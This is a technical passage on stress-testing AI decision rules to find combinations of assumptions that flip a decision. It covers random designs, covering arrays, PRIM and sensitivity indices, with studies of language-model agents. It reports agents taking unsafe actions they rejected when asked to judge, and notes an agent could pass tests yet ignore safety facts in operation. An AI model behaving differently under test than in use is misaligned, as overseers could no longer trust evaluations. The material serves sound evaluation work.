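Suppose that flips fill a fraction v of the space. One random point misses them with probability 1 − v, and n independent points all miss them with probability (1 − v)ⁿ. To find at least one flip with confidence c, the tester needs (1 − v)ⁿ to be no more than 1 − c. Taking logarithms gives

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − v)

rounded up to a whole number. For 95% confidence and a small v, this is close to 3/v.

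| Closing cost | Share of settings that flip | Random runs for 95% confidence | Chance of a flip within 21 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 27 | 91% |
| 14 | 1.2% | 244 | 23% |

With the same 21 runs, one-at-a-time testing finds neither flip, and a greedy chain finds both if the tester can see the margin.

The number of parameters, d, does not appear in the formula. The barrier's eight irrelevant parameters add nothing to the cost, because they leave the flips' share of the space unchanged. The tester doesn't need to know where the flips are or which parameters cause them. They do need to decide how small a region is worth finding, since v is unknown before the search. (How much to claim when no flip turns up is a question for the report on the results.)

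The formula assumes that the AI's decision always flips inside the region. If a language-model agent closed the barrier in only 60% of samples there, finding one flip at a cost of 14 would take 407 runs instead of 244.

It also assumes independent random points, which rules out computer-optimised designs. *Uniform Maximum Projection Designs for Computer Experiments* (2026) explains that there is no known formula for the probability that an optimiser places a point in a given region. That probability depends on the number of points, the details of the algorithm and the particular solution it reached. A tester who wants to quote a confidence level should therefore use plain random points, even if an optimised design would probably do at least as well.

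A flip found this way doesn't show which parameter caused it, because the run differs from the baseline in all ten. Yu and Joseph (2026), in *Space-Filling One-Factor-At-A-Time Designs*, point out that space-filling designs can't isolate the effect of a single parameter unless the analyst fits a model or makes further assumptions. Their compromise is to run many small one-at-a-time tests, each from its own starting point, positioned so that all the points together leave few gaps. Earlier attempts to spread out Morris's passes had pushed the points towards the edges of the space and left the interior empty. Yu and Joseph also offer a version that uses some of the runs for unrestricted points, which covers the space better but ranks the parameters less accurately.

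For a single flip, a method that needs fewer runs is enough. The tester resets each parameter to its baseline value in turn, keeping the others where they are, and notes which resets undo the flip. For the barrier, this takes ten more runs. Resetting w or p usually restores the original choice, but resetting any of the other eight parameters never does.

### When more parameters cost more runs

The number of random runs needed rises steeply with the number of parameters that have to change together. If a flip requires each of k parameters to be in the top tenth of its range, then v is 0.1ᵏ. For 95% confidence, the tester needs 29 runs when k is 1, 299 when k is 2, 2,995 when k is 3 and close to 30,000 when k is 4. The total number of parameters in the model doesn't affect these figures.

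A grid uses runs much less efficiently. With three values for each of ten parameters, it needs 3¹⁰ = 59,049 runs. These cover only nine different combinations of w and p, each repeated 6,561 times with different values of parameters that don't matter. Every additional parameter triples the number of runs.

Distance is another way to define coverage. The fill distance of a design is the largest distance from any setting in the space to its nearest test point. Testing with a small fill distance can prove that no flip exists. If the fill distance is h and the margin falls by at most L per unit of distance, no setting in the space flips the decision as long as every tested margin exceeds Lh.

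This proof requires too many test points as d grows. A ball with a radius of half a range, used earlier to show how little of the box one-at-a-time testing covers, fills 0.25% of a box with ten parameters. Covering that box takes at least 402 such balls, and covering one with twenty parameters takes at least 41 million. The real numbers are higher because the balls overlap and stick out of the box. Lin and Tang (2022), in *Latin Hypercubes and Space-filling Designs*, call good coverage of a high-dimensional space with a limited number of points "very ambitious, if not hopeless". They advise spreading the points evenly over a few parameters at a time. That advice suits stress tests because two settings that differ only in water temperature and gate noise can be far apart and still lead to the same decision.

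### Hitting every box

A third goal, between finding one region and coming close to every setting, is to hit every box of a given size. A box is the set of settings that meet a lower and an upper limit on each parameter, such as "w above 1.6, p above 0.08, everything else free". The dispersion of a design is the volume of the largest box that contains no test point. Let N(ε, d) be the smallest number of points that can hit every box filling more than a fraction ε of the space.

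If ε is a half, one point in the centre is enough for any number of parameters, because every side of a larger box covers more than half of its range. For smaller boxes, Ullrich and Vybíral (2017), in *An upper bound on the minimal dispersion*, proved that for every ε below a half and every d of at least 2,

N(ε, d) ≤ 128 · log₂(d) · (1 + log₂(1/ε))² / ε²

Going from ten parameters to a hundred only doubles this bound, because a large box can't restrict many parameters severely. A box that fills 1% of the space can limit at most six parameters to half their range or less, and at most 43 to nine tenths or less. The rest can take almost any value, so most of the added parameters have little effect on whether a point lands in the box.

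Trödler, Volec and Vybíral (2023), in *A tight lower bound on the minimal dispersion*, showed that nobody can improve on this much when the boxes are fairly large. They proved that

N(ε, d) > log(d) / (1920 · ε² · log(1/ε))

for ε between 1/(4√d) and 1/4. With ten parameters, this covers only boxes with at least 7.9% of the space. Smaller boxes cost more. When ε is below both 1/√d and 1/8, the number of points is at least a constant times √d/ε, according to Trödler, Volec and Vybíral (2025), in *Lower bounds on the minimal dispersion of point sets via cover-free families*. It can't grow much faster than d itself, since Arman and Litvak (2024), in *Minimal dispersion on the cube and the torus*, proved an upper bound of 16e · d · ln ln(8/ε) / ε for every ε below 1. So the logarithmic growth is real, but it holds for a fixed box size once d is large enough, and not for very small boxes in a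 space of moderate dimension.

With uniform random points, the number of runs needed grows at least in proportion to the number of parameters, d. Hinrichs, Krieg and colleagues (2019), in *Expected dispersion of uniformly distributed points*, proved that for ε below about 4%, it takes at least d/(2eε) runs before the largest empty box shrinks, on average, to a fraction ε of the space. To construct an empty box, they take d random points, find the parameter on which each point is highest, and cut the box off just below that value. With many parameters, a point's highest value is almost at the top of the range, so each cut removes little. After d cuts the box contains none of the points and still holds, on average, at least 37% of the space. Ullrich and Vybíral avoid this problem by drawing their points from a grid that stays clear of both ends of every range, so a point can't miss a box because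 of a parameter whose range the box almost spans.

For a tester with ten parameters, the constants in these bounds matter more than the rate of growth. For boxes that fill 1% of the space, Ullrich and Vybíral's bound is about 248 million points. An older bound that Hinrichs and colleagues list, 8d · ln(33/ε) / ε, grows in proportion to the number of parameters, d, but is only about 65,000 points. Ullrich and Vybíral's logarithmic bound becomes the smaller one at roughly 200,000 parameters. Both are upper limits, and the number of points actually needed may be far lower.

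| Goal | Runs, 10 parameters | Runs, 20 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Hit one region with 1% of the space, with 95% confidence | 299 | 299 |
| Hit every box with 1% of the space | 120 to 65,000 | 120 to 130,000 |
| Come within half a range of every setting | At least 402 | At least 41 million |
| Run a grid with three values per parameter | 59,049 | 3.5 billion |

A tester who wants to know whether a flip exists needs only the first row. The tester doesn't know where the flip region is, but the AI's decision rule fixes its location before anyone draws a point. Hitting every box is worth the extra runs when many people will later use the same test points to check many different rules.

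### What an even spread adds

A Latin hypercube of ten runs always includes one in the top tenth of any given parameter's range, while ten random runs have a 65% chance of including one. This is an improvement if a single assumption can flip the decision, and it requires no extra runs.

A Latin hypercube is barely better than random sampling at hitting a joint condition, such as w and p both being in their top tenths. In a ten-run Latin hypercube, exactly one run has w in its top tenth, and that run has a 10% chance of also having p in its top tenth. Ten random runs have a 9.6% chance of including such a pair. Some designs guarantee that every pair of values is tested, unlike an ordinary Latin hypercube.

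The same limit applies to a tester estimating what share of settings flip the decision. Lin and Tang give a formula for the variance of an average over many runs. With a Latin hypercube, it equals the variance from a random sample minus the part due to main effects, the average effects of each parameter on its own. For the share of flips in the barrier case, the formula shows that a Latin hypercube reduces the variance by about 45% at a closing cost of 10 but only 19% at 14, where more of the effect depends on w and p being high together.

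Maximin designs tend to push points towards the boundary of the space unless they are restricted to Latin hypercubes, as Lin and Tang note. That can help a stress test of a planner, since a multilinear margin is smallest at a corner. If every run puts each parameter at one end of its range, chosen at random, each run has a one in four chance of having both w and p high. Eleven runs are then enough to find the barrier's flip with 95% confidence, whether the closing cost is 10 or 14. But a design that tests only corners can miss reversals in the interior, like the one in GPT-5.4's advice to the elderly customer, and it can't estimate how much of the space flips.

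### From scattered flips to a rule

A list of a hundred settings at which the barrier closes is hard to act on. Scenario discovery condenses it into a short rule. The usual tool is the patient rule induction method, or PRIM, which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. It works like this:

1. Start with a box that contains all the runs.
2. For each parameter, try cutting off the 5% of runs with the lowest values, then the 5% with the highest.
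3. Make the one cut that leaves the highest share of flips in the box.
4. Repeat until the box holds only a few runs, then choose one of the boxes along the way.

The method is patient in the sense that each cut is small, so one bad cut does little harm.

Suppose the tester has 1,000 random runs of the barrier with a closing cost of 10, and about 107 flip. Removing the 5% of runs with the lowest w loses no flips and raises their share from 10.7% to 11.3%, while a cut by water temperature leaves the share about the same. PRIM therefore keeps trimming low values of w and p. The table shows two boxes the tester might choose between and the expected number of runs in each.

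| Rule | Runs in the box | Flips in the box | Share of the box that flips | Share of all flips in the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w above 1.2 and p above 6% | 141 | 103 | 73% | 96% |
| w above 1.3 and p above 7% | 78 | 75 | 96% | 70% |

A box's density is the share of its points that flip the decision, and its coverage is the share of all flips that fall inside it. No box scores 100% on both, because the true boundary is a curve. Someone deciding when to put a human on duty would want the wider box, which misses few flips. The narrower box better describes when the AI will almost certainly close the barrier.

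PRIM needs a good supply of flips, because a small number can make an irrelevant parameter look important. At a cost of 14, the same 1,000 runs contain about 12 flips. Even though water temperature is irrelevant, there is a 7% chance that all 12 fall in the upper four fifths of its range. With eight irrelevant parameters and two ends to each range, the tester should expect about one false condition of this kind. The tester can check a suspicious condition by drawing a second batch of points within the box that PRIM proposes and seeing whether the condition makes any difference.

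Scenario discovery comes from robust decision making, an approach that tests a plan against many possible futures instead of one forecast. In 2010, Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert used it on a proposal that the United States should get a quarter of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025. The policy was expensive in 89 of their 882 simulated futures, which differed in nine uncertain parameters. On these data, PRIM can find a box that limits only four of the parameters, including the supply of biomass, and contains 87 futures. The policy was expensive in 67 of those, so the box has a density of 77% and a coverage of 75%. Its four conditions are much easier for a policymaker to use than a list of 89 futures.

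### Points in places that never occur

Evenly spread test points cover the full range of every parameter, but the combinations that can happen may fill only a small part of the space. Suppose the ten parameters form five related pairs, such as wind speed and wave height, and half the combinations within each pair can't happen. Then only about one in 32 of the points describes a possible night.

This changes the result as well as the number of runs needed. Under the earlier rule, the weight on flood damage can't exceed 1.2 once the surge probability passes 7%. At a closing cost of 10, 77% of the flips that an even spread would find break this rule. When the tester rejects the impossible settings before running them, the share of settings that flip the decision falls from 10.7% to 2.8%, and the number of runs needed for 95% confidence of finding a flip rises from 27 to 108.

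Impossible points do more damage when the tester uses them to train a model. Cestero, Quartulli and Restelli (2025), in *Building surrogate models using trajectories of agents trained by Reinforcement Learning*, compared ways of collecting data for a surrogate, a fast model that imitates a slow simulator. The surrogate predicts the next state from the current state and an action. They collected 100,000 samples with each method. Random sampling, Latin hypercubes and Sobol' sequences covered the whole state space. The other methods recorded the states that agents passed through in the simulator. One agent acted at random, one had learned to do the task well, and one had learned to visit as many different states as possible. A mixed dataset combined samples from all three agents.

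The table gives the average R² of the surrogates over all the test datasets. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score below 0 means the surrogate predicts worse than always guessing the average.

| Task | Sobol' | Latin hypercube | Random | Mixed agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar (2 state variables) | 0.9995 | 0.9995 | 0.9995 | 0.9987 |
| CartPole (4 state variables) | 0.981 | 0.977 | 0.971 | 0.850 |
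| Ant | Below −1 | Below −1 | Below −1 | 0.573 |
| HalfCheetah | Below −1 | Below −1 | Below −1 | 0.549 |

Ant and HalfCheetah are simulated walking robots with many more state variables than the other two tasks. Even sampling drew each variable from −10 to 10, and a body with jointed legs can reach few of the resulting combinations. The agents produced only states the simulator could reach. The explorer's data made the most difference, and without it the mixed dataset was hardly better than the data from the random agent or the skilled agent alone.

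The comparison has two limits for a stress tester. First, the averages depend on the choice of test data, which included states from the agents' own paths, and surrogates trained on agents' data did poorly on states from the rest of the space. Second, Cestero and colleagues measured prediction accuracy, and a sample that trains a good surrogate may not contain a flip. Still, the three ways of covering the whole space came within 0.01 of one another on the simple tasks and all failed on the hard ones. The region sampled mattered far more than how evenly the points were spread. For the barrier, the archive of past nights is the equivalent of an agent's path. A tester could draw some points from the archive and the rest evenly from the settings that pass the plausibility rules, because the archive contains no nights worse than those the town has already had.

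Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Where World Models Break*, removed impossible settings before searching for situations in which a world model, a learned simulator that an AI uses to plan, makes large prediction errors. In their main task, an agent pushes a block to a goal. The positions of agent, block and goal give six coordinates, and five values for each make 15,625 combinations. The researchers discarded those in which the block was less than 80 pixels from the agent or the goal, which left 12,016.

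Each search could test 64 situations, and the researchers ran every method 64 times. Random search found an error above their threshold in seven of its 64 searches, or 10.9%. The detection formula then implies that about 0.18% of the situations, or some 22 of the 12,016, produce such an error, and that random search would need roughly 1,700 tries for a 95% chance of finding one. These estimates are rough because they rest on so few successful searches.

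Guided methods did much better. One fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the error in untested situations and how uncertain each prediction is. It then tests where the error might be highest, and it succeeded in 40.6% of searches. Shi and colleagues' method, BasinLens, also takes the worst situations found so far and changes one coordinate at a time. This combines a search of the whole space with something like a chain. BasinLens succeeded in 54.7% of searches, although its lead over the plain Gaussian process could be due to chance (p = 0.061).

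The errors recurred when Shi and colleagues repeated the selected situations with new random seeds. The average error was 1.311, compared with 1.186 for the task's default starting position. In a separate set of situations, they changed one coordinate of each of the eight worst cases to a neighbouring value. The error still averaged 1.252 across these neighbourhoods, compared with at most 0.608 in neighbourhoods around ordinary situations. The failures therefore fill small regions, as assumed in the detection formula. Shi and colleagues caution that a valid situation may not be common, so these results don't show how often the model would fail in use.

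Random search was competitive where failures were less rare. In a set of 431 situations, the researchers counted a search as successful if it found one of the worst 5% within 32 tries. The formula predicts an 81% success rate for random points. Random search succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 80% for the standard version of BasinLens and 96% for two modified versions. On four Atari game tasks, either random search or a Gaussian process did best.

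All of the guided methods need a graded score, such as the size of the prediction error, so they can't help find the first flip when only the agent's choice is visible.

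## Finding flips that need several changes at once

A tester who suspects that a flip needs several changes can choose which combinations to test, instead of following the margin or relying on random points. The best choice depends on why one change isn't enough. Several changes may each reduce the margin a little until it reaches zero, as with the barrier at a closing cost of 10. Or one change may increase the effect of another, as at a closing cost of 14.

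### Small losses that add up

In *AgentPulse*, Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) rank 50 AI agents by a weighted sum of their scores for benchmark results (35%), adoption (25%), community sentiment (20%) and the health of the surrounding software project (20%). When they changed one weight at a time by 10 percentage points, rescaling the other three to keep the total at 100%, no agent moved by more than one place. When they changed two weights at once by only 5 points each, trying all 24 combinations of pairs and directions, the largest move was two places.

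Their published scores for two coding agents show how this can happen. Claude Code leads Cline by 0.017 overall. It scores higher on benchmarks and sentiment, while Cline scores higher on adoption. The totals imply that Cline also scores higher on project health. The table shows the lead under different weights.

| Weights raised | Claude Code's lead over Cline |
|---|---|
| None | 0.017 |
| Adoption, by 5 points | 0.004 |
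| Project health, by 5 points | 0.005 |
| Both, by 5 points each | −0.019 |

Neither change alone puts Cline ahead, but the separate reductions in Claude Code's lead add up to 0.025, which is more than the lead, so adding them is enough to predict this flip. Making both changes reduces the lead by more than 0.025 because the weights have to sum to 100%. If only adoption's weight rises, some of its 5 extra points come from project health, where Cline is also ahead. If both weights rise, all 10 points come from the two scores on which Claude Code leads. If the weights didn't have to sum to 100%, the effects would add exactly.

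A flip of this kind may need many changes. Suppose each of ten parameters can take 1 off a margin of 9.5, and their effects add. Only one of the 1,024 corners then flips the decision, so a random search would almost never find it. For a planner, though, the additive check predicts the flip, and one run at the worst corner confirms it.

### Changes that only work together

Adding up the effects of individual changes gives the wrong total if one change has little effect until another is in place. *Do Interactions Matter?* (Box, 1989) describes an experiment at the bearing manufacturer SKF. The engineer Christer Hellstrand tested two settings for each of three features of a ball bearing: the heat treatment of the inner ring, the osculation of the outer ring (how closely its groove fits the balls) and the design of the cage that holds the balls apart. The cage made little difference, but increasing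 osculation and heat treatment together made the bearings last five times as long.

Manufacturers had made such bearings for decades without noticing this. Box thinks they probably missed it because most engineers changed one factor at a time. He compares these engineers to someone who puts a female rabbit in a hutch, takes her out, puts in a male, and concludes that rabbits don't breed.

Box was replying to people who argued that interactions are unimportant, or that a change of scale can remove them. The second argument does hold for the barrier. The AI closes it when 100wp exceeds C, which is the same as

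log w + log p > log(C/100)

On this scale, the effects of w and p add. Raising either parameter to its maximum multiplies the weighted damage by 1.8, so raising both multiplies it by 3.24. At a closing cost of 14, the decision flips once the damage exceeds 2.8 times its baseline, so the logarithmic additive check predicts the flip that the ordinary check missed. It also avoids the ordinary check's false alarm at a closing cost of 0.1, because lowering both parameters divides the damage by 25, and the AI would choose to wait only if the damage fell by a factor of 50.

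This works because the barrier's margin compares a single product with a constant. If the margin added several products, such as flood damage and shipping delays, taking logarithms would no longer separate the parameters. Logarithms wouldn't help with the bearings or the rabbits either, because each change did little or nothing alone.

A tester who sees only the AI's choices can't tell the two kinds of flip apart, because at the ends of the ranges the barrier's AI makes the same choices whether the cost of closing is 10 or 14.

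### Running every combination, or a fraction of them

A full factorial design runs every combination of the chosen values, which takes 2ᵈ runs for d parameters with two values each. The effect of w is the average margin when w is high minus the average when it is low. The interaction of w and p is half the difference between the effect of w when p is high and its effect when p is low. With ten parameters, the 1,024 runs are enough to estimate 1,023 effects, including the interaction among all ten parameters. For the barrier, only three of these effects are nonzero.

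A fractional factorial design runs only some of the combinations, chosen so that the tester can still measure the main effects. Leaving out the other combinations causes aliasing, which means that the tester cannot tell certain effects apart. Suppose a tester studies w, p and water temperature in four runs instead of eight. In a standard design, the water is warm when w and p are both high or both low, and cold otherwise.

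| Run | w | p | Water | Margin, cost 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Low | Warm | 13.8 |
| 2 | High | Low | Cold | 12.2 |
| 3 | Low | High | Cold | 12.2 |
| 4 | High | High | Warm | −2.2 |

Warm water has no effect on the margin, but it appears to lower the average by 6.4, from 12.2 in the cold runs to 5.8 in the warm ones. The difference comes from the interaction between w and p, which has exactly the same pattern across these four runs as water temperature. Repeating the runs would give the same misleading estimate more precisely, and only running the four missing combinations can correct it. The flip still appears in run 4, but the tester may blame the wrong parameter.

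Testing a larger fraction of the possible combinations mixes fewer effects together. With ten parameters, a 16-run design mixes main effects with interactions between pairs. A 32-run design separates main effects from pair interactions but mixes some pair interactions with each other. Separating all 45 pair interactions takes 128 runs, and even then each estimate may include interactions among three or more parameters.

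Sengupta (2026) used such a design in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* to test five changes to a small language model: a gate on its attention layers, a different optimiser, extra normalisation, "expert" layers that activate only in part, and a hybrid that replaces most of the attention layers. Testing every combination once would have taken 32 training runs. Sengupta trained only the 16 combinations with an odd number of changes switched on, each twice, from different random seeds.

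In this half of the combinations, each pair's interaction is aliased with the interaction among the other three changes, so the two can't be estimated separately. For example, the estimate for the gate and the optimiser also includes the interaction among normalisation, experts and the hybrid. Sengupta notes that training each model twice measures the random variation but can't remove this ambiguity. An estimate could even be small because two large effects cancel out.

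The main gains were mostly additive. On average, the experts cut the model's prediction error by 0.098, the optimiser by 0.051, the hybrid by 0.037 and the normalisation by 0.019. The largest interaction estimate, between the optimiser and the hybrid, was 0.012. If the three-way effects are negligible, switching on either one reduces the other's benefit by about 0.024, which is more than the average benefit of the normalisation.

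Testing one change at a time can be misleading. Adding the gate to a model with none of the other changes cut the error by 0.019, so someone testing this way would have kept it, but it had almost no average effect across the 16 combinations. The model with all five changes still had the lowest error of the 16. It's unknown whether that model would do better without the gate, because the model with only the other four changes is in the half of the combinations that Sengupta didn't run.

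### Covering every pair in six runs

A tester needs only one run containing two particular values to find a flip that requires both. A covering array of strength t is a set of runs in which every combination of values of any t parameters appears at least once. It can be much smaller than a factorial design because it doesn't need the balance that a factorial design uses to estimate effects.

The array below has strength 2 and covers ten parameters with two values each. H and L are the high and low ends of each range, and columns 3 to 10 are the barrier's eight irrelevant parameters.

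| Run | w | p | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Choice, cost 10 or 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L | L | L | L | L | L | L | L | L | L | Wait |
| 2 | H | H | H | H | H | H | L | L | L | L | Close (flip) |
| 3 | H | H | H | L | L | L | H | H | H | L | Close (flip) |
| 4 | H | L | L | H | H | L | H | H | L | H | Wait |
| 5 | L | H | L | H | L | H | H | L | H | H | Wait |
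| 6 | L | L | H | L | H | H | L | H | H | H | Wait |

Run 1 sets every parameter low, which gives low with low for every pair. In the other five runs, each parameter is high three times, and no two parameters are high in the same three runs. There are ten ways to choose three runs out of five, one for each parameter. Any two of these choices share at least one run, which gives high with high. Each also includes a run the other lacks, which gives high with low and low with high. The six runs therefore contain all 180 combinations of two values, whichever columns w and p occupy.

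The array finds both barrier flips, at costs of 10 and 14, and the tester only needs to see the AI's choice. It takes six runs plus one for the baseline, a third of the 21 runs in which one-at-a-time testing found nothing. Six runs that set each parameter randomly to either end of its range would find the flips only 82% of the time.

The cost rises slowly with the number of parameters. For two values each, n runs can cover all pairs among as many as

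C(n − 1, ⌈n/2⌉)

parameters, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a, and the brackets mean rounding up. Eight runs are enough for 35 parameters and ten runs for 126. Covering larger combinations costs more, because t parameters with two values have 2ᵗ combinations and each needs its own run. For ten parameters, covering all triples takes 12 runs and all sets of four takes 24. More values per parameter also cost more, but about 15 runs cover all pairs for ten parameters with three values each, compared with 59,049 for the full grid.

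Choosing t requires guessing how many assumptions a flip involves. The best-known evidence comes from software bugs. In 2004, Richard Kuhn and Dolores Wallace of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Albert Gallo of NASA compared failure reports for medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. Depending on the system, a single condition triggered 29% to 68% of the faults. One or two conditions accounted for 70% to 97%, up to three accounted for 89% to 99%, and no fault needed more than six.

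These figures are only a rough guide for decision models. A bug often depends on a few specific conditions in the code, whereas a score can add up small contributions from every parameter. An array of strength 2, 3 or 4 would miss the flip that needed all ten parameters at their worst values, unless one of its runs happened to use exactly that combination. The additive check catches such flips, so a tester with access to the margin should use both methods.

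An array tests only the values the tester picks. If "high" meant 1.5 for w, the array would find no flip with a closing cost of 14. Other parameters can also hide a flip. Suppose the parameter in column 3 raised the closing cost to 17 when high. It is high in runs 2 and 3, so the barrier would stay open in both. The flip would then depend on three parameters, and the tester would need an array of strength 3 to be sure of finding it.

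A flip in an array also doesn't identify its cause. If a single pair of values caused both flips, it must appear in runs 2 and 3 and in none of the runs where the AI waited. Six pairs do, all drawn from high values of w, p and parameter 3 and a low value of parameter 10. Resetting these four parameters one at a time from run 2, as with a flip from a random point, identifies the cause in four more runs. In 2020, Kuhn and other colleagues proposed a similar comparison for explaining an AI classifier, which looks for combinations of features that are common in one class and rare outside it.

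### How much each parameter matters

A tester with plenty of runs may want to know which parameters have the most influence over the whole space, including through interactions. If the parameters vary independently, the variance of the margin splits into a part for each parameter alone, a part for each pair, and so on. The first-order index of parameter i is the share due to i alone. Its total-effect index also includes every interaction that involves i:

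Tᵢ = E[Var(M | all parameters except i)] / Var(M)

In words, hold every other parameter fixed, measure how much the margin varies as i changes, average this over all the settings of the others, and divide by the total variance. Sobol', the mathematician behind the Sobol' sequence, devised the decomposition. Ratto and Saltelli (2002), in *An Efficient Approach to Deal with the Curse of Dimensionality*, describe how to estimate both indices for every parameter from N(d + 2) runs. One version works like this:

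1. Draw two separate tables, A and B, each with N random settings.
2. For each parameter, make a copy of A and replace that parameter's column with the one from B.
3. Run every row of the d + 2 tables.
4. To estimate Tᵢ, average the squared differences between the results from A and from the copy for parameter i, halve this average, and divide by the variance.

With N = 1,000, the analysis takes 12,000 runs for the barrier's ten parameters. Estimating all 1,023 parts of the variance separately would take about a million runs. Ratto and Saltelli cut this to 67,000 by comparing the copies with each other as well as with A, but the number of runs still grows exponentially with d.

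For the barrier, the formula gives the exact indices. The parameters p and w have the same indices, and the other eight have indices of zero.

| Quantity | First-order index of w | Total-effect index of w |
|---|---|---|
| Margin, at any closing cost | 45% | 55% |
| Flip or no flip, cost 10 | 23% | 77% |
| Flip or no flip, cost 14 | 9% | 91% |

A parameter can have a large effect on the variance of the margin and still be unable to flip the decision. Changing the closing cost moves every margin by the same amount, so the variance stays the same. At a closing cost of 17, the total-effect index of w would still be 55%, but the margin would never fall below 0.8, so no flip would exist. When the baseline margin is small, a parameter with little effect on the variance can flip the decision. At a closing cost of 5.1, the baseline margin is 0.1. If the cost is uncertain by 0.2 either way, that uncertainty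 accounts for about 0.1% of the variance, but lowering the cost to 4.9 flips the decision.

A tester can also go wrong by calculating the indices for one option's score instead of the margin. Damage that occurs whether or not the barrier closes could account for most of the variance in both scores, but it cancels out of the margin.

The last two rows of the table avoid these problems by using 1 for a flip and 0 for no flip. They also show how much the flip at a cost of 14 depends on the combination, since w alone explains only 9% of it. But these indices, like PRIM, need many flips, so the method suits a tester who has already found flips and wants to decide which assumptions to research further. A parameter whose total-effect index is zero can stay at its baseline in later tests.

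In *Interpretable epistemic uncertainty decomposition in sequential generative models via polynomial chaos surrogates*, Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Ubaru and colleagues (2025) applied these indices to policies with uncertain rewards. They trained a few dozen GFlowNets, networks that build an object step by step and favour objects with high rewards. They gave each network a different plausible version of the reward and summarised the differences between these versions in a few numbers. Then they fitted a polynomial that predicts the probability of each action from those numbers. The indices can be calculated directly from the polynomial's coefficients, without further sampling.

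In one task, the network chose the conditions for a chemical reaction, using yield predictions based on 30% of the available data. Its choice of additive varied about 2.5 times as much across the different rewards as its choice of catalyst. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues conclude that a chemist could trust the choice of catalyst and should check the additive. The ranking is plausible, but the polynomial was least reliable for the additive. Its 95% intervals contained the results from new networks 77% of the time for that step and at least 97% of the time for the other three. The five numbers representing the reward also captured only 30% of the variation in predicted yields. Each number blends many rewards, so a high index for one number doesn't point to a single goal parameter.

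In another of their tasks, a small network wrote arithmetic sequences and decided when to stop. Near the end of a sequence, the predicted probabilities of stopping fell into two groups, close to certain under some versions of the reward and only moderate under others. A single variance-based index can't distinguish this split from a smooth spread around the average, yet the split is what a tester looking for flips would most want to know about.

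### Interactions in language-model agents

Experiments that cross several features of a prompt give the clearest evidence that language models respond to combinations. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* combined five rewordings with five levels of stakes and three conditions of authority. In one authority condition, the right choice was debatable. In the other two, everyone affected and everyone in charge agreed, in one for the action and in the other against it. Each of the nine models gave 10,500 answers across three scenarios.

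At a single level of stakes, rewording the scenario moved one model's rate of choosing an action by up to 99 percentage points. For eight of the nine models, the largest such spread was over 50 points. These spreads alone don't show that wording and stakes interact, and the paper reports no interaction term, but the averages suggest that the effect of wording can depend on the stakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade to the elderly customer 96% of the time at the lowest price and 2% at the highest. With averages this close to 100% and 0%, the five rewordings can differ by at most 20 points at the lowest price and 10 at the highest. At prices in between, where the model chooses less consistently, wording could matter much more. A tester who checked harmless rewordings only at the baseline could easily conclude that they never matter.

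In the authority conditions, two facts that together should have flipped the decision often failed to do so. In a scenario about a financial service's data policy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always disclosed the details itself instead of linking to the policy. It kept disclosing them even after the legal team reported errors in the internal documents and the customer asked for the link.

*SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured interactions directly, using 300 purpose-written pairs of situations in which an agent is about to act, for example by uploading a file. The two situations in a pair differ in one fact, such as whether a policy permits the transfer, that makes the action safe in one and unsafe in the other. A model's sensitivity is how many percentage points less often it takes the action in the unsafe situation than in the safe one.

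They then varied the prompt in two ways. It presented the answer either as a decision only, with nothing executed and no next turn, or as an ordinary step in the task. It also either limited the model to the action or stopping, or let it choose any other available action as well. The last column gives the predicted sensitivity when the answer is an ordinary step and the model can choose any available action. As in a one-at-a-time test, this prediction is the first column plus the effect of each change made alone.

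| Model | Decision only, two choices | Decision only, open | Ordinary step, two choices | Ordinary step, open | Predicted by addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 68.3 | 49.2 | 49.2 | 42.2 | 30.1 |
| Mistral | 44.8 | 35.1 | 19.9 | 38.2 | 10.2 |
| Gemma | 28.1 | 25.0 | 2.2 | 18.0 | −0.9 |
| GLM | 36.1 | 25.7 | 0.1 | 3.1 | −10.3 |
| DeepSeek | 41.1 | 32.8 | 42.1 | 9.7 | 33.8 |
| MiniMax | 48.6 | 40.9 | 32.1 | 40.6 | 24.4 |

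Addition was wrong by 12 to 28 points for every model. It underestimated the sensitivity of five models and overestimated DeepSeek's by 24 points. Sensitivity can't fall far below zero, which explains part of the error for Gemma and GLM but not the results for Mistral or DeepSeek. The models chose one of the additional options in only 111 of 43,200 responses, but offering those options still changed how they responded to the safety fact.

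This matters when testing an agent by pausing it and asking for a decision, because DeepSeek's sensitivity was 41 points in that format and 10 in the format closest to normal operation. Asking for a judgement was even less informative. When Chen and colleagues asked whether the unsafe actions should go ahead, DeepSeek blocked 53% of them, but it took 89% of them when acting as the agent. A barrier agent could likewise respond correctly to a raised surge probability in a test but ignore it in real operation.

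Changes interact harmfully in some models but not in others. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) tested every combination of three output formats, three personas and three levels of urgency on 164 programming problems. GPT-4o-mini solved 73.8% of them with a plain prompt. Adding up the separate effects of a JSON format, an expert persona and moderate urgency predicted 85.4%, but with all three together it solved 73.2%, about the same as with the plain prompt. The two GPT-4.1 models, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions more closely, did slightly better on average than the separate effects predicted. All of these models are now old, so the difference between the two families is more informative than the exact scores.

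Three features can also interact in ways that testing them in pairs doesn't reveal. In *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, Shi, Pang and Li (2026) gave agents the same actions through two interfaces, structured tool calls and typed commands. They then tested all eight combinations of how the prompt described the actions, what format the agent had to answer in, and how it received feedback. For Qwen3-14B on a shopping task, the three-way interaction was 37.8 percentage points.

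That figure concerns the share of readable responses that the system accepted as valid actions, not how often the agent changed its decision. In the same task, switching the whole interface from typed commands to tool calls shifted the model's choices by only 6 points, from searching towards clicking. A tester who counted every rejected command as a decision to wait would report formatting errors as flips.

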